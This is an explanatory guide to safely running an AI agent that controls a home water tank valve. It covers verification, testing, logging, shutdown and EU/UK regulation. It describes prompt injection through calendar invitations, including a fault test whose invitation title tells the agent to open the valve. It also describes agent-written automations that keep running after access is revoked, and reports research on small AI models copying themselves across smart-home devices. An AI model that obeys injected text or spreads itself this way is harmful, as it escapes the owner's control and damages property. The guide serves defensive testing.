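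If a model checker examines every state and finds no forbidden one, it has proved that the rules are safe in the model, but the real tank may behave differently. In the eight-state example, the valve shuts when its five minutes are up. If grit holds the real valve open, the house can reach a state that the proof ruled out.

The owner can add "stuck open" to the model as another condition of the valve. The model checker will then report a violation whatever the rules are, because no command can shut a stuck valve. This result shows that the owner needs to fit a second valve or an overflow pipe instead of rewriting the software.

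Devices can also affect one another through the room they share. A heater may warm the air enough to trigger a rule that opens a window, although neither device has sent the other a message. IotSan doesn't model what happens to the room after a command. Ding, Hu and Cheng, who built IoTSafe to deal with such effects, noted that very little earlier research had examined them.

Nobody can list the states of a large language model in this way, but the owner can leave the model out of the proof. The model checker allows the agent to send any command at any time. If the checker and the firmware still keep the simulated tank at or below 800 litres, the result holds for any AI model, even one that is following an attacker's instructions. The proof doesn't show how often the agent will make a mistake that the rules allow, such as filling the tank while the plumber has the outlet pipe off. The owner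 can only find that out by running the agent many times and counting those mistakes.

### How many clean trials an AI model needs

The formula for fills without a mistake also works for an agent's commands. After *n* independent trials without a bad command, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, where the 3 is a rounded value of −ln(0.05). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons who had not yet had a particular disaster, and gave it for *n* above 30. For a house where an agent sends 200 commands a day, it gives:

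| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Bad commands this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | Two a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | One every five days |
| 219,000 | 1 in 73,000 | One a year |

The true rate may be far lower, but the trials can't show that. At 20 seconds per decision, 219,000 trials take 51 days on one simulated tank, or about half a day on a hundred. With real five-minute fills, the same trials would take more than two years, plus the time to empty the tank. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1 in 630.

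All this assumes that the trials resemble real use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often failures will happen. If an agent fails 20 of 500 trick requests, its owner has learned a lot about its weaknesses but can't conclude that it will fail 4 per cent of the time at home.

Counting faults can mislead as well. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

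The trials also have to be independent, and repeats of the same request aren't. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in about 5.5 per cent of responses even with the models' randomness setting at zero, so trying each request once isn't enough. But if the owner runs 30 different requests a hundred times each, and failures depend mainly on the wording, the 3,000 trials give little more information than 30 would. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

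Rare failures can also cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on mathematical problems and found that failures were concentrated at a few specific input values. If the tank's agent makes mistakes only with durations in seconds, and the test requests all used minutes, it could pass 219,000 trials and still fail every day once someone moves in who says "300 seconds". A vendor's model update can also introduce frequent failures, even if nothing in the household changes, and so can a new prompt, sensor or tool. After any such change, the earlier test results no longer apply, and the owner needs new trials before relying on the system again.

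Safeguards greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose every bad command would overflow an unprotected tank, and the owner will accept one overflow in a hundred years. The agent sends 7.3 million commands in that time, so without safeguards it would take almost 22 million clean trials to show that the agent meets the owner's limit. If the checker lets through one bad command in ten and the float switch fails one time in a hundred, only one bad command in a thousand causes an overflow. The agent can then send one bad command in 7,300 and still meet the limit, which reduces the number of clean trials needed to 21,900. With a cheap float switch that fails one time in ten, the number rises to 219,000.

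As before, the multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently. A second language model that reviews the agent's commands might miss one bad command in a hundred on average, but miss nearly all the bad commands caused by a text that misleads both models. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) assumes that safeguards built on the same language model tend to fail together. It argues that joint failures are easier to bound when one safeguard uses a separate model of the physics. A float switch is better still for this purpose because it doesn't process text.

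### Causing faults on purpose

Waiting for faults to happen by chance takes too long, so the owner should cause them. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, simulated failures of devices and messages broke nine requirements that the apps had met while everything worked. Most of these tests are easiest with the real controller and a simulated tank:

| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
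|---|---|---|
| Lost network | Unplug the gateway during a fill | The valve starts to close within 60 seconds of the last renewed permission |
| Late message | Hold back "open" for 20 minutes, then deliver it twice | The firmware refuses both copies and reports why |
| Stuck sensor | Fix the sensor's voltage at the value for 600 litres | The valve closes at its time limit, and the checker refuses the next opening because the level hasn't risen |
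| Wrong clock | Set the controller's clock 20 minutes slow, set the level to 850 litres and send an expired "fill to 800" | The valve stays shut because the tank is above the target, and the controller reports that its clock is wrong |
| Hostile text | Send a test account an invitation whose title tells the agent to open the valve | The valve stays shut unless a person approves that exact command |

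A slow clock makes an expired command look fresh, so the clock test checks whether another limit protects the tank when the deadline fails. Faults can also coincide. The five faults make ten pairs, and the owner can test them all in a day or two. A stuck sensor with a lost network is a good pair to start with, because the cloud can't correct the controller's mistake.

An agent that ignores one hostile invitation may obey a more convincing one, so the owner should also replace the agent with a short script that sends the most harmful commands the rules allow, as fast as it can. The system passes if the level never goes above 800 litres and the valve is never open for more than two minutes in any hour without approval.

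At least one test should use real water. The hose should lead to the drain, and somebody should stand beside the hand valve. The owner then overrides the software's limits and lets the tank fill until the float switch trips. If the water rises much past 913 litres, either the switch or the valve needs attention.

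## Monitoring, stopping and legal duties once the system runs

A tank that passes its overflow test can still fail two years later, after limescale has built up in the valve and the AI vendor has replaced the model twice. To notice such changes, the owner needs a record of normal operation and alarms that go off when the system deviates from it.

### What to record

The log should let somebody reconstruct what happened without asking the agent. For each command, it needs to show who or what asked, which model version made the choice, what that model had read, what the checker decided, what the device reported and what an independent sensor measured. An entry for a night fill might be:

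```
{
  "number": 412,
  "time": "2026-12-04 03:00:05",
  "asked_by": "tank-agent, on the owner's request of 1 December",
  "model": "vendor-model-2026-11-18, prompt version 7",
  "inputs": ["level 590 litres at 02:59:48",
             "calendar event 8841, from an outside sender"],
  "request": "open 2 minutes",
  "checker": "accepted, rules version 12, 6 minutes used in past day",
  "approval": "not needed",
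  "device_report": "opened 03:00:08, closed 03:02:08",
  "measured": "flow meter 84 litres; level 672 litres at 03:03:00"
}
```

Two minutes of flow at 40 litres a minute accounts for 80 of the 84 litres, and the other four came in while the valve was closing. If the total rises to 110 litres over the winter, somebody should check the valve.

The checker should write the first part of the log entry before it sends the command, so that a crash leaves an unfinished entry instead of none. It should log refused requests too. It should also record the model version, because a vendor can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and a run of bad requests may have begun when the model changed.

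After a prompt injection through a calendar event, the most useful log entry is the one that records the event. It should include the event's text as well as any link, because the attacker can delete the invitation afterwards. Copies of everything the agent reads soon add up to an archive of the household's private messages, so the owner might keep the text for 90 days and the rest of the entry for longer. The agent should not be able to edit any of the log.

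### Alarms

| Alarm | Rule for the tank | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reported and measured state disagree | The valve reports "closed", but the flow meter still shows water 20 seconds later | A jammed valve or a welded relay |
| The level creeps up | It rises by more than 10 litres in an hour with the valve shut | A valve that leaks |
| Requests rise in number | 13 or more in a day, when five is normal | A confused agent, a new model or a stolen token |
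| The same request repeats | A third identical request within ten minutes | Lost replies that the agent treats as failures |
| Readings stop | No level reading for five minutes | A dead sensor or a lost connection |

A slowly rising tank level needs its own alarm because a check one minute after each command can't detect a small leak. A valve that passes half a litre a minute when shut lets in 720 litres a day. If the household uses 400 litres a day, a tank that starts at 800 litres overflows in about 15 hours. The float switch can't stop the leak because it cuts a current that is already off. Over an hour at night, the leak adds 30 litres, which is clearly detectable even if each reading is off by up to five litres.

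The count of requests has to include refused ones. The checker never accepts more than 15 minutes of opening in a day, so a log of only accepted commands would look fairly normal even while an agent sent hundreds of requests. The threshold of 13 is a compromise. If an agent makes an average of five independent requests a day, it will make ten or more by chance about once a month, and 13 or more about once in 500 days. Real requests cluster, for instance when guests arrive, so the owner should expect somewhat more false alarms than that.

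After any of these alarms, the checker should block further "open" commands until a person has investigated. The alarm should also sound a buzzer in the house, and the buzzer should work without the cloud.

### Stopping the system

Revoking a misbehaving agent's access does not cancel the commands it has already sent. If the agent opens a valve for five minutes and the owner revokes its token after one, the platform will refuse the agent's next message, but the firmware will keep the valve open for the remaining four minutes and let in another 160 litres. The platform will still deliver an "open" command queued for a disconnected device, because it accepted that command while the token was valid. If the device shadow's desired state is "open", revoking the token will not change it.

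Short-lived permissions that expire unless renewed solve part of this problem, but only if the program that renews them loses its access. If the checker holds the valve's credential and so does the renewing, the valve stays open until the accepted time runs out.

A safer order is:

1. **Stop the water.** Switch off the valve's power at the wall. If water still flows, close the hand valve on the inlet pipe.
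2. **Revoke the senders' credentials.** Cancel the agent's tokens, including any that let it obtain new ones, and disconnect it, because MQTT brokers normally check a client's identity only when it connects. Leave the tank controller's certificate alone, since its readings show whether the level has stopped rising.
3. **Save the evidence, then clear what is waiting.** Copy the log and the queued messages before deleting anything.
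4. **Return to manual control.** Set the controller to ignore remote commands, and fill the tank by hand until somebody has found the cause.

The third step takes longest because commands can wait in several places, and clearing one doesn't clear the others:

| Where a command may be waiting | How to remove it |
|---|---|
| A stored MQTT session | Reconnect under the same client name with the "clean start" option, which discards the old session |
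| A retained message | Publish an empty retained message to the same topic |
| An Azure cloud-to-device queue | Purge the queue for that device |
| An AWS job | Cancel the job, with the "force" option if a device has started it |
| A device shadow or twin | Replace the requested state with "closed" or a low setpoint |
| An automation that the agent wrote | Delete it from the home's own hub |

The last row is easy to overlook. An agent with access to Home Assistant may have written a rule that fills the tank every night. The hub runs that rule under its own permissions, so the tank keeps filling after the agent's token stops working.

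This order suits a device that is safe when off. For an engine's cooling valve, the first step is to open the valve by hand. A vendor with 10,000 tanks can't reach their wall switches, so it has to send "close" to all of them before revoking anything, and rely on the firmware's time limits for any tank that is offline.

The household should practise responding to the alarm, because the water reaches the brim only 150 seconds after it trips the float switch. Someone who takes three minutes to hear the alarm, find the stairs and remember which switch to use will find 20 litres on the floor. Labelling that switch would help and costs nothing.

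### Updates and lost skills

An update can invalidate every test described so far, so a vendor should send it to a few tanks before the rest. A small trial reliably catches only common faults. If an update breaks one tank in 50, a trial on 100 tanks has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one that breaks. If it breaks one in 1,000, the chance is about 10 per cent, and in a fleet of 10,000 the fault will probably appear only after the other 9,900 tanks are updated. The controller should therefore keep the previous firmware and return to it if the new version fails to start or can't read the level. It should also block updates while the valve is open.

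Airlines faced the loss of manual skill long before CISA and its partners warned plant operators about it. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that constant use of autopilots could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. For the same reason, someone in the house should fill the tank without the software twice a year. This also exercises the hand valve, which may stick during a flood if nobody has turned it for five years.

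### When the maker closes the cloud service

Google disconnected its first two generations of Nest thermostats from its app in October 2025, but owners could still control the heating from the dial on the wall. Owners of Neato robot vacuums lost more when their cloud service ended. The vacuums could still clean at the press of a button, but without their schedules or maps. Neato's parent company, Vorwerk, had closed the brand in 2023 and promised at least five years of cloud service, but announced the end of that service about two years later.

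Belkin closed the service behind most of its Wemo plugs and switches on 31 January 2026. Those that owners had already linked to Apple's HomeKit kept working from a phone, because HomeKit can reach them over the home network. Buyers can check for a local connection like this before buying. The tank's controller should have a button that changes the setpoint.

A stranger may be able to take over a device that keeps trying to reach a closed service. If the maker lets the service's internet domain lapse, the stranger can buy it and obtain a genuine certificate for it. A device that accepts any valid certificate for that domain would then take the stranger's commands. The owner should block such a device from the internet, which also limits the harm from security holes that nobody will repair.

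### Anthropic's warning about small AI models

Zhou and Freeman (2026) warn about old, poorly secured devices in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which Anthropic published on 12 October 2026. They write that small AI models may be months away from being able to copy themselves between cheap connected devices without human help. Nobody could stop such a program from one central point, and it could work out how to use unfamiliar devices. They expect it to spread slowly, with the number of copies taking days to double.

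Even a slow infection can reach many devices within months. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, one would become about a thousand in a month and about a million in two, assuming that enough vulnerable devices existed.

The experiments show less than the warning might suggest. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that a much larger open model, GLM-5.2, completed the process, reaching all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software had started the models, that the models had instructions to spread, and that the target machines had no passwords. The date is Zhou and Freeman's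 projection, which assumes that small models will keep improving at their past rate and so match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

Nicolas Papernot, a computer engineer at the University of Toronto whose team had published similar research in June, told CTV News that smart-home devices are poorly secured because people thought of them as low-value targets (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Hackers’ new weapon could soon hide in your smart home*). He thought the new part was that several cheap devices can share the work of running one model.

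The tank's microcontroller is far too small for that, but a gateway might not be. A program that controlled the gateway could send the valve any command the gateway is allowed to send. The precautions that work against ordinary malware also work here: unique passwords, prompt updates, a separate network for household devices, and removing devices that no longer receive fixes.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

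The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, including the tank's controller. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix being available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. Makers submit all of these through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and described on its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page.

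These reporting duties cover even products the maker no longer supports, according to *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The duty to repair vulnerabilities lasts only for the support period. A maker could therefore have to tell the authorities that criminals are opening valves it no longer supports, but have no duty under this law to fix them.

Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the non-binding guidance that the Commission adopted in July. Makers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. If the valve can't do one of its jobs without the maker's own cloud service, that service counts as part of the product. The careless broker policies behind the Romo and Shark faults would then be a legal problem for the maker as well as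 a problem for its customers. But the duty to provide security fixes for five years doesn't oblige the maker to keep the service running.

The act also requires a product to record relevant internal activity, including access to its functions, and to let the user opt out of this recording. The tank's owner should leave it on.

An update that changes a product's purpose or significantly alters its security risks can legally make it a new product, which needs a new assessment. Letting outside AI agents open a valve that only the maker's app could open before might well count as such a change. Anyone who makes such a change and sells the result takes on the maker's duties, so an installer who adds an agent to tanks bought from another company should get legal advice first. A household that only uses its tank has no such duties under the act.

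### The UK's rules for connected products

The UK has regulated consumer connected products since 29 April 2024, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. A maker may not ship products that all share the same default password. It must publish a way for people to report security problems and state how long the product will receive security updates. The law sets no minimum period for updates, so a maker that publishes a period of one month meets that requirement. Fines can reach £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

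These rules would not have caught the Romo fault, because each vacuum had its own token and a server lacked the necessary check. They also place no duties on the person who uses the tank.

### Machinery and AI

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It covers powered equipment with moving parts, such as a farm's mixing tank with a motorised stirrer. It excludes many household appliances that come under other product laws, so it may well not cover a domestic tank valve.

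The maker of the mixing tank would have to design it so that neither a connection to a remote device nor a lost wireless link can create a hazard, and so that the controls withstand foreseeable attacks. The machine must keep a record of each new version of its safety software for five years after the upload. If a learning system makes safety decisions, the maker must also ensure that the machine records data about those decisions and keeps the data for a year. An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. The regulation applies to makers and sellers, while a farmer with employees has separate duties under workplace law.

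The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk AI. An AI system inside a product counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and the law covering the product requires a third-party assessment. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act in July, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is meant only for convenience, automation or efficiency. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that AI whose failure would endanger people's health and safety still counts as a safety component.

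An AI model that replaced the tank's float switch would clearly have a safety function, but an agent that fills the tank for convenience would not, and its failure threatens property more than health. A general assistant that the owner connects through MCP is even further from the definition, because its provider never intended it to control valves.

The act's compliance deadlines have also moved, to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products and 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone kinds on the act's list. That list includes safety components in the public water supply, so a utility using AI to prevent dangerous pressure would face the earlier date. It would then need a competent person to oversee the system and would have to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

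The amendment also moved machinery to a part of the act where most AI duties no longer apply directly. Machinery law is to include corresponding requirements later, and according to Orrick the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to adopt the detailed rules. Until then, the maker of a mixing tank with an AI controller mainly has to follow the Machinery Regulation's own provisions.

### Standards for AI in safety equipment

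The European Union acknowledges in the amendment that the delay was partly due to late technical standards. Functional-safety standards, which cover equipment such as interlocks and emergency stops, contain little guidance on AI. The 2010 edition of the general standard, IEC 61508, mentions AI as a way of correcting faults and advises against that use at every safety grade except the lowest.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a fuller treatment, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in January 2024. It distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function, AI that helps engineers develop one, AI that affects one indirectly, and AI that is kept completely separate from one. The tank's agent can't operate the float switch, but it affects how often the switch has to act, so its influence is indirect. If the owner let the agent silence alarms or change the 800-litre limit, the owner would need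 much stronger evidence that it was safe.

TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no requirements. The committee's successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has three parts, for requirements, guidance and examples. As a technical specification, it can contain requirements that a maker chooses to meet or a customer writes into a contract, but it ranks below a full international standard. Neither document by itself gives a maker a legal presumption of compliance with EU law, and neither covers how a householder should supervise an agent.

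### Two floods

The gaps are easiest to see by comparing an attack with an honest mistake:

| Rules | Attackers open valves through a hole in the maker's cloud | An agent misreads the level and floods one basement |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | The maker must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of it | No report, because nobody attacked the tank |
| UK connected-product rules | No report, unless the maker broke one of the three rules | The same |
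| Machinery Regulation, for equipment it covers | The maker must have designed the controls to withstand foreseeable attacks | The maker must have designed the controls so that errors don't create a hazard |
| AI Act, once its high-risk rules apply | No report, because no AI was involved | A report only if the agent is high-risk, which this one probably isn't |

Under these rules, nobody would have to tell the tank's maker, the agent's vendor or other owners about the second flood, so the same mistake could recur in many houses without anyone connecting the cases. A prompt injection is also hard to classify under them. If a stranger's email misled another company's agent, the tank may have carried out a valid command, and its maker could argue that its product had no vulnerability.

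The owner may still be able to claim compensation. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers damage to a home. It applies to products sold after that date. The claimant normally has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, and evidence such as entry 412 would help. The entry would also show whether the owner had caused the damage by typing the limit as 8,000.
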